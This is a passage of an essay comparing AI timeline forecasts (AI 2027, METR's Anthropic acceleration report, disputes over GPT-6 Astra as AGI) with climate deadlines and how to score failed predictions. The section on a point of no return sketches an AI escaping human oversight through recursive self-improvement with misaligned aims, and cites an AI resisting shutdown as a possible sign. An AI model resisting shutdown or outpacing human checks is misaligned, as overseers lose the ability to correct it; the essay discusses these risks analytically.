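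### The title year and the medians behind it

In the scenario, the AI agents of mid-2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. A fictional company automates all of its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In the worse of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity around the middle of 2030.

The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, according to Eli Lifland, a co-author with an outstanding forecasting record, in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Lifland's own median was 2031. The two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he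 chose 2030 in case the model was missing something, then added a year to reach AGI. So neither man thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027.

Since then the group has changed both its dates and the milestones they refer to, so anyone comparing two of its announcements needs to know which milestone each one concerns.

| Milestone | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does the work of an AI company's best software engineers, faster and more cheaply |
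| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task (what the group now means by AGI) |

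Here are the two main forecasters' medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Around 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

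### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In 2025 both men pushed back their median dates for AGI, mainly because they had changed their minds. A median drifts later as years pass without AGI, but both had given AGI almost no chance of arriving that year, so eight months without it should have moved their dates by only weeks. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected faults in its model and after a trial by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. In the trial, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools than without them.

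In December the AI Futures Project replaced the model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The group attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

Newspapers reported these dates as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, reported that autonomous coding would now come in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Part of the apparent delay came from comparing the scenario's 2027 date, chosen as a most likely year, with new figures that were medians. The AI Futures Project protested that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

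The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that the forecast had slipped by about four years. He recalled that the original forecast had seemed close to fortune-telling because it named a specific year, and he recommended treating the new dates as material for a thought experiment.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo gave several reasons, most of them concerning METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast depends heavily on how fast this horizon doubles. In early 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about 7 months for the whole period since 2019 and about 3.5 months since 2024, though the second estimate rested on few data points. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used 4.5 months as a compromise. The December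 model used 5.5, and in April Kokotajlo changed this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. If a milestone is ten doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it from 55 months away to 40.

The other large change was a judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one-year tasks. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. Nobody has measured the right requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they began extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers instead. Their dates became slightly earlier.

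### The update of 10 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of work inside the company, data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

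Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 90% gain is roughly a 70% gain. A 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up progress much less, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers don't increase. The group says a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress puts reality five months ahead of the scenario.

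All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. For AI that could automate all white-collar work, they put the chance before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They tried several methods, and most of them pointed to 2027:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
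- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

The first three assume that progress does not speed up further as AI automates more of the research, so the authors consider them cautious in that respect.

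February 2027 is the least trustworthy of these dates. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The runs that survive the filter therefore come from the extreme end of the model's forecasts, and the authors could not yet explain why the model had just been so wrong.

METR's figure may also be too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR counts other companies' models. Applying the same 80% share to 1.4 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.3. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is the top of the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR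 said that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger by comparison.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR gave little weight to the most spectacular number, employees' estimate that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered informal polls on the company's chat system very weak evidence.

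The November 2026 forecast is also closer to the scenario than the authors' own views were when they published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in the second half of 2027, a year that both main forecasters would have bet against at publication but would have bet on by November 2026.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a leap were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become godlike, but that the best models were instead performing at similar levels. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

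Nothing Sacks described was due by then. *AI 2027* had forecast stumbling agents for August 2025, with the best coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-5 scored about 75%, and the best systems came close to the forecast in late September. Progress ran a month or two behind the scenario in its first half-year, which doesn't refute a forecast about 2027. Sacks was more accurate about the clustering, which has lasted. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's newest model had caught up with Anthropic's on a widely used index of AI ability.

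Krishnan used the word "imminent" without giving a date to compare. The December 2025 review by the AI Futures Project found that the most bullish companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were talking about 2027 and 2028, while a combination of forecasting sites gave an even chance by 2030. A disappointing model in August 2025 was modest evidence against all of these forecasts, but none of their dates had passed. In a famous forecast from April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. If Krishnan had waited a few months, he could have correctly called that forecast wrong.

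Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction, and when its authors moved their dates later, he declared it "postponed". That was a fair report of what they then believed, since Kokotajlo's median had slipped by about two years. But as a verdict on AI it relied on their judgement, which Marcus did not trust, and less than a year later their forecast had returned to 2027. Anyone who counted the first revision as evidence against short timelines has to count the second as evidence for them, or count neither.

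JD Vance, the US vice-president, mentioned the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. Three months later, advisers in the same administration dismissed such warnings. GPT-5 was an odd test of the scenario, because its decisive events begin in early 2027, about a year and a half after the model came out.

### Which way forecasters have erred

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that events moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65% when they averaged within categories first, as they preferred, and 75% as a simple average over individual predictions. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

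They calculated that at 65% of the forecast pace, the story's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives August 2027 to about November 2028, which would make *AI 2027* seven months to a year too early.

Some readers thought even 65% was generous. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the score mainly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to the scenario's plot, how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, the authors had estimated the real figure at only 17% of what they predicted. Nine months later, METR's report put roughly the same quantity ahead of the scenario. The change probably reflects partly a real jump and partly two estimation methods that are not fully comparable.

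Metaculus forecasts also give some support to people who thought the early dates were too early. For much of 2023 and 2024, the site's community expected "weakly general AI" in 2026 or 2027, but in July 2026 its forecast was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a chat test against human judges, solve language puzzles, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old Atari game with little practice. A company with far more capable systems might never build one that does all four, so the date may have slipped for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI.

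Most of the recent errors have been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many of his figures come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events. The table adds two forecasts whose predicted dates were too early.

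| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human by about the end of 2025 | It was not | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | About 75%, and close to 85% by late September | Slightly early |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Too low |
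| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too late |
| Most of the panel: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April | Too late |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too low |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, and mathematicians have not finished checking it | Probably 28 years late |

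Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

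Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Early in the curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks trivial, so forecasters tend to expect the next rise to be another two points.

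Most of the things he scored are benchmarks and revenue. The cautious forecasters did well on the questions that matter most to ordinary people. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, the best-known short timeline, offers an explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He thinks AI could take a long time to go from being able to do 90% of office jobs to actually doing half of them, with only an even chance that the gap is under ten years. His median date for AI being able to do 90% of office jobs is 2034, and he gives it a 25% chance by 2027.

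An expert who underestimates AI's maths scores for next year may still be right about when AGI will arrive, if passing such tests is easier than doing a job. Long-range surveys are a poor guide to that date. In a 2023 survey, the median date AI academics gave for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question described it.

So far, experts as a group have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would advance, much as Brysse and colleagues suspected climate scientists of underestimating climate change. *AI 2027* has slightly overestimated the pace, which is the smaller error. A reader who had planned around the scenario since April 2025 would have been closer to the truth about AI's abilities than one who planned around the median expert, but further from it about jobs.

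### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September, which gave the timeframe "by the end of the decade", was the first of several warnings. He reported what people building AI believe could happen, and whether they believe it can be checked before the decade ends. After METR's report, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Neither works at an AI company, but both know the field well, and their views are at least as pessimistic as the one Coxon described. Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of profiting from the publicity.

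In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton gave 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people, and in autumn 2026 he spoke of "maybe a year". When the phrase is quoted by itself, it is unclear what will have happened by then, so critics and supporters will be able to argue in late 2027 about whether he was right. Hinton's record with dates is mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and radiologists are still in demand ten years later.

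Lifland's wording has the same weakness. In the discussion that followed, one participant wondered, half seriously, whether people had already lost control three months earlier, and asked what others meant by humanity no longer being in control. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon answered that the phrase was confusing because some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. An automated coder is at least defined by a choice that a company would make, but no one has proposed a test for whether humanity is still in control.

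Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tied his warning to the pace of AI development, asking the industry in an essay published on 12 September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump rejected it. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The adviser who had declared the doomers wrong a year earlier had been responding to a mood in the technology press, but by now the heads of the leading companies were also issuing warnings.

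METR then reported that Anthropic, whose head was asking for a slowdown, had doubled the speed of its AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defended the redactions because publishing the causes would show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to take the most important evidence for a 2027 date on trust. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

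Some people who share the fear about AI thought others had overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asked why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He advised distrusting both plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

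Warnings have continued since. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a second essay by Amodei, which lists five things that AI legislation should include, and notes that OpenAI has agreed to let in outside evaluators in some form. If such measures slow the companies, a superhuman AI researcher may not arrive in 2027. That would not mean the November forecast had failed, because it was conditional on there being no substantial slowdown. The condition appears in brackets after the date but not in the title.

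## Where a capability milestone differs from a warming limit

A climate deadline is usually tied to a warming limit such as 1.5°C, while most AI dates refer to a capability milestone. Critics cite old climate warnings to dismiss AI warnings, while other people cite climate change as a warning that came true. Both groups assume that the two kinds of warning can fail in the same way, which is true in some respects but not others.

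### Knowing when the milestone has arrived

Scientists can use thermometer readings to determine whether the world has warmed by 1.5°C. They have to choose a baseline, an averaging period and a way of measuring temperature at sea, but these choices change the date of crossing that limit by only a few years.

AGI has no equivalent measurement, and in September 2026 this led to a public dispute. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported.

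The most discussed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when extra software preserved its internal reasoning between moves. Both were records. But Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

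Even the higher score changed before the launch. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and two Stanford doctoral researchers blamed this and other shifting figures on companies that rerun tests under slightly different conditions to get the best result. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. OpenAI probably switched to the better run, a mild form of what the researchers described.

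The people arguing about Astra also applied different standards. Huang gave none in September, though he had given one in March, when he also declared AGI achieved, Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that recent research papers contradicted Huang's claim and proposed new ways to measure AGI. A comment in Nature had already declared the problem of creating AGI solved in early 2026, in a passage the blogger treeofwoe quotes in *Well, That Happened Fast*. Gary Marcus used ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. In November, Ethan Mollick, a business professor, set his own standard for a newer Anthropic model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

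| Who | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in Nature, early 2026 | Can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can | AGI already exists |
| Huang, March 2026 | Can create a company worth $1 billion | Achieved |
| Huang, September 2026 | None given | Arrived with Astra |
| ARC Prize, September 2026 | Can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Does not claim that Astra is AGI |
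| Marcus, September 2026 | Completes at least eight of ten hard tasks | Astra might manage one or two |
| Mollick, November 2026 | As good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost", for Fable 5.2 |

Sources disagree on whether Brockman had a definition of AGI in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition or a test.

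Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of his ten tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (Diario TI, 2026). The tasks are demanding. One is to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which most well-educated adults couldn't do either. The consultancy Forrester made this objection in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accusing critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. The objection has some force, since Marcus had also helped develop a separate definition that he could have used. But he and Brundage fixed the ten tasks in 2024, so they did not choose them to exclude Astra.

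Researchers have proposed tests of machine intelligence since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. One is whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another is whether a machine could do the jobs that people do for pay. The AGI Society concluded that none of them is generally accepted.

Under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights would end at that point (Microsoft, 2025). In February 2026 the companies still said that the contract's AGI definition and procedure had not changed (Willison, 2026). In April they dropped the AGI clause, and Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 whether or not OpenAI declares AGI, The Decoder reported. The panel therefore had no role when the argument over Astra began five months later.

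Some measurements of AI do move smoothly, as temperature does. Zvi reported in December that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its basic models over time (roughly, how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) and had suggested using it to pace development. METR's time horizons are another example. These quantities resemble the concentration of CO2 in the air, but nobody has agreed on a perplexity that counts as dangerous in the way that governments agreed on 1.5°C.

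The economist Basil Halperin would watch real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth, he argues, real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so forecasts of 10% growth imply real rates of around 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres. Two MIT economists found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Anyone can look up interest rates, but they reflect investors' expectations for the economy rather than what AI can do. Frightened investors might also buy government bonds, which would push rates down as AI became more powerful.

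The same dispute has already started over superintelligence. In October the researcher Alex Turner said it could be a year to 18 months away. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had used the company's AI to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

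The comparison with a warming limit fails on measurement when a prediction gives a date but no written test, such as "AGI by 2028". Someone who had predicted AGI by the end of 2026 would already be right by Huang's standard and wrong by Marcus's. The comparison partly holds for a milestone with a written test. The bet between Marcus and Brundage, which runs to the end of 2027, covers ten specific tasks, so people may disagree about whether a particular screenplay deserves an Oscar, but they will be judging the same tasks.

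### What a passed date shows

The world will almost certainly miss the IPCC's benchmark for 2030. Each tonne of CO2 will then warm the planet as much as before, and the case for cutting emissions will be no weaker. Missing the benchmark will show only that governments did too little, a possibility the scientists who calculated it never ruled out. A failed forecast of an event, by contrast, counts against the forecaster, as the failed prediction of an ice-free Arctic counts against Gore.

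Most of the famous climate dates are deadlines for action, while most AI dates are event forecasts. The comparison between climate and AI holds for event forecasts, but it fails when a missed deadline for action is treated as a false prediction. AI forecasters should therefore lose more credibility if 2028 passes without the events they predicted than climate scientists lose if the world misses a 2030 deadline. How much more depends on how confident the AI forecasters were.

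Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, another gives 20%, and a listener has no reason to prefer either. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 40% chance and the second had given it 80%. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the even starting odds by the ratio of those chances, which gives 2 to 1 in favor of the second forecaster. The listener should then be about 67% confident in the second forecaster's view, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the first forecaster's view is better.

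| First forecaster's chance | Second forecaster's chance | Odds if the date passes quietly | Odds if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the second | 3 to 1 for the first |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 to 1 for the second | 10 to 1 for the first |

When nothing happens after a warning of a small risk, we learn little about whether the warning was right, which was Mueller's complaint. A quiet outcome had a 90% chance on a 10% forecast and a 99% chance on a 1% forecast, so it moves even odds between the two forecasts only to 1.1 to 1 in favor of the lower one. It would take eight independent warnings, all followed by nothing, to move the odds past 2 to 1. But a single quiet year refutes a forecaster who claimed certainty. Failed predictions are therefore much stronger evidence against people who said an event would happen than against people who gave it a one in ten chance.

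An event can also count heavily against a forecast that called it very unlikely. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's November figures implied. If METR is right, the evidence would favor a rival 20% forecast over the model's by more than 5 to 1. That would be a worse failure than a missed 60% forecast, and it would have come from excessive caution.

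Kokotajlo's median dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but none of the years he named has ended yet, so nothing has happened that could prove any of those medians right or wrong. Even so, critics often count each change in a forecaster's date as another failure.

Forecasts that cover overlapping periods are not separate tests, even after their dates have passed. Suppose the first forecaster, who gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, publishes a revised estimate of 70% by the end of 2029, while the second moves from 20% to 40%. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2029, a critic may count two failures, each favoring the second forecaster by 2 to 1, and multiply them to get odds of 4 to 1. But the revised forecasts also cover the years up to 2027, so the critic has counted those years twice. The first forecaster gave a 30% chance that the milestone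 would not arrive by the end of 2029 and the second gave 60%, so the odds are still 2 to 1. The last two years did not change the odds because, once 2027 had ended without the milestone, both forecasts implied the same 25% chance that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

Successive forecasts also tend to share their mistakes. The three updates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2026 all used versions of one model, and the April and November updates also relied on METR's data. If the model has a serious flaw, several of these dates will be wrong because of that one flaw.

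The predictions for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded are better tests, because their dates had arrived and they covered different things. They are still only partly independent, since one better model can raise several benchmark scores at once.

### When people act on the warning

Emission cuts delay the date when warming reaches a limit, and a pause in training AI models would delay a capability milestone in much the same way. But it is much harder to tell afterwards whether an AI milestone came late because people acted or because the forecast was wrong than it is for a warming limit.

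Climate scientists can separate errors in emissions forecasts from errors in climate models because countries count their emissions independently of temperature. This allowed Hausfather, Schmidt and their colleagues to adjust old projections for actual emissions. An equivalent correction for AI would need a reliable formula linking money, chips and researchers to progress. The AI Futures Project's model is an attempt at one, but its predictions recently proved far off.

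Lifland and colleagues made their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause happens and no such researcher appears in 2027, they may have been right about AI, and the pause they called for may have prevented it. They may also have been wrong, and it would not have appeared that year even without a pause.

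A milestone can also arrive late partly because companies slowed down and partly because the forecast was wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in December 2027 if nobody slows down, companies then pause for six months, and the milestone arrives in December 2029. The pause explains about six months of the delay, and the forecaster's error explains the other 18. If the milestone has still not arrived by December 2029, the error is at least 18 months.

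A pause also reduces how far a quiet 2027 shifts the odds between the forecasters who gave 60% and 20%. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that a pause was long enough to push any arrival past 2027, a quiet 2027 has a 70% chance on the first forecaster's view (half of 100% plus half of 40%) and a 90% chance on the second's. The odds then move to about 1.3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If the pause was certainly long enough, they do not move at all.

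This lets forecasters credit their own warnings for every quiet year, and critics are right to be suspicious. Forecasters can answer them by stating before the date what would count as a slowdown. "Substantial" is open to interpretation, as events in 2026 have already shown. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but by early December the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. One person could cite the abandoned rollout as a slowdown, while another could cite the later release as proof that there had been none.

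A pause in AI may also have a less lasting effect than an emissions cut. If a country closes a coal plant for good, the CO2 the plant would have emitted stays out of the air. When a training pause ends, companies could catch up quickly using chips and ideas they gathered during it. In that respect a pause resembles solar geoengineering, which Asayama and colleagues described as borrowing time that people have to make up for later. With AI, people would do that by using the pause to make the systems safer or to agree on rules.

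OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. If he is right, few forecasts that assume unhindered progress will be tested under that condition.

### A cliff edge or a slope

Critics of climate deadlines objected that a countdown suggests a cliff edge. Even scientists who stress tipping points do not think action becomes useless past 1.5°C, but many people who warn about AI do believe in something like a cliff.

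Zvi defines the "point of no return" as the time when human decisions can no longer, in practice, change the outcome. In the usual argument for such a point, a company builds an AI that can do all of the company's AI research, then uses each system to help build a better one until no person there can check the work. If the first system's aims differ from what its makers intended, each round may widen the gap. By the time the system's behaviour looks alarming, people may be unable to stop it. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the recipe for such a system, so one careful company might not contain the danger.

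Zvi thinks people would gradually lose the ability to change course, rather than lose it in a single dramatic moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point after which it is gone. He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point during 2027. He distinguishes it from the dates when AI takes over AI research, when an AI takeover becomes visible, and when everyone is dead. A warning that gives one year without specifying which of these events the year refers to is hard to judge.

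Others expect change without a sudden break. Halperin forecasts something like the dot-com boom for the next five years, "but twice as fast and twice as hard". A survey he helped to run found that most groups, from members of the public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Mollick describes Fable 5.2 as "jagged", meaning that it matches experts in some parts of a task and falls well behind people in others. When he told it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce its first newsletter for sales reps. If abilities arrive this unevenly, AI may overtake people in one kind of work at a time, which would give people a chance to notice and correct problems.

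Gradual change can still be dangerous. Some people use "humanity losing control" to mean gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This is closer to the usual picture of climate change, where harm accumulates and some of it is permanent.

Whether the comparison holds depends on whether AI develops gradually or passes a point of no return. If change is gradual, the climate critics' advice applies to AI as well, and a countdown to a last chance would mislead people. If there is a point of no return, following their advice could be dangerous, because a government that is a year late in controlling AI might lose its only opportunity, whereas a year's delay in cutting emissions leads to higher costs.

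A claimed point of no return is also hard to test, because it could pass without any visible sign. The "100 months" campaign had this problem when its countdown ended in 2016. People who put a date on losing control of AI could reduce the problem by naming an observable event, such as an AI system successfully resisting an attempt to shut it down.

### How far the experts agree

The IPCC's range of 2030 to 2052 for reaching 1.5°C came from one panel answering one question. The panel assessed the published research, defined "likely" as at least a two-in-three chance, and sought governments' approval for the summary. Individual scientists had their own best estimates, such as Allen's of around 2040, but they all meant the same thing by 1.5°C.

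Dates given for AGI range from the past to the next century. The Nature comment put its arrival before February 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Zvi would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Marcus wrote earlier this year that "10-20 years" would still be a short time to prepare. The 2023 survey of AI academics had medians as late as 2116.

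Differences in definition explain part of this spread, but forecasters who agree on the definition still disagree about the date. The comparison with climate fails in this respect, because a campaigner in 2018 could cite an assessed range of dates for reaching 1.5°C, while nobody can honestly say that "the science" gives a year for AGI.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. In 2007 the IPCC agreed on a sea-level range that later assessments raised. Agreement among AI forecasters can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The six forecasters who wrote the November update all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they use the same model and relied heavily on the same METR report.

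### Who gains from the warning

The commercial interests in the two cases are nearly opposite. Fossil-fuel companies gained from doubt about climate change because it delayed limits on what they sold, while AI companies may gain from the belief that their product is about to become enormously powerful.

Huang, for example, declared AGI in reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" and whose company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang's post also promised that 400,000 more chips would follow. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its customers. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, though, as The Next Web notes, this doesn't make the claim false.

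Nvidia's share price fell 2% on the first trading day after the claim, while that of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI, which suggests that investors were responding to Astra itself rather than to Huang's label for it.

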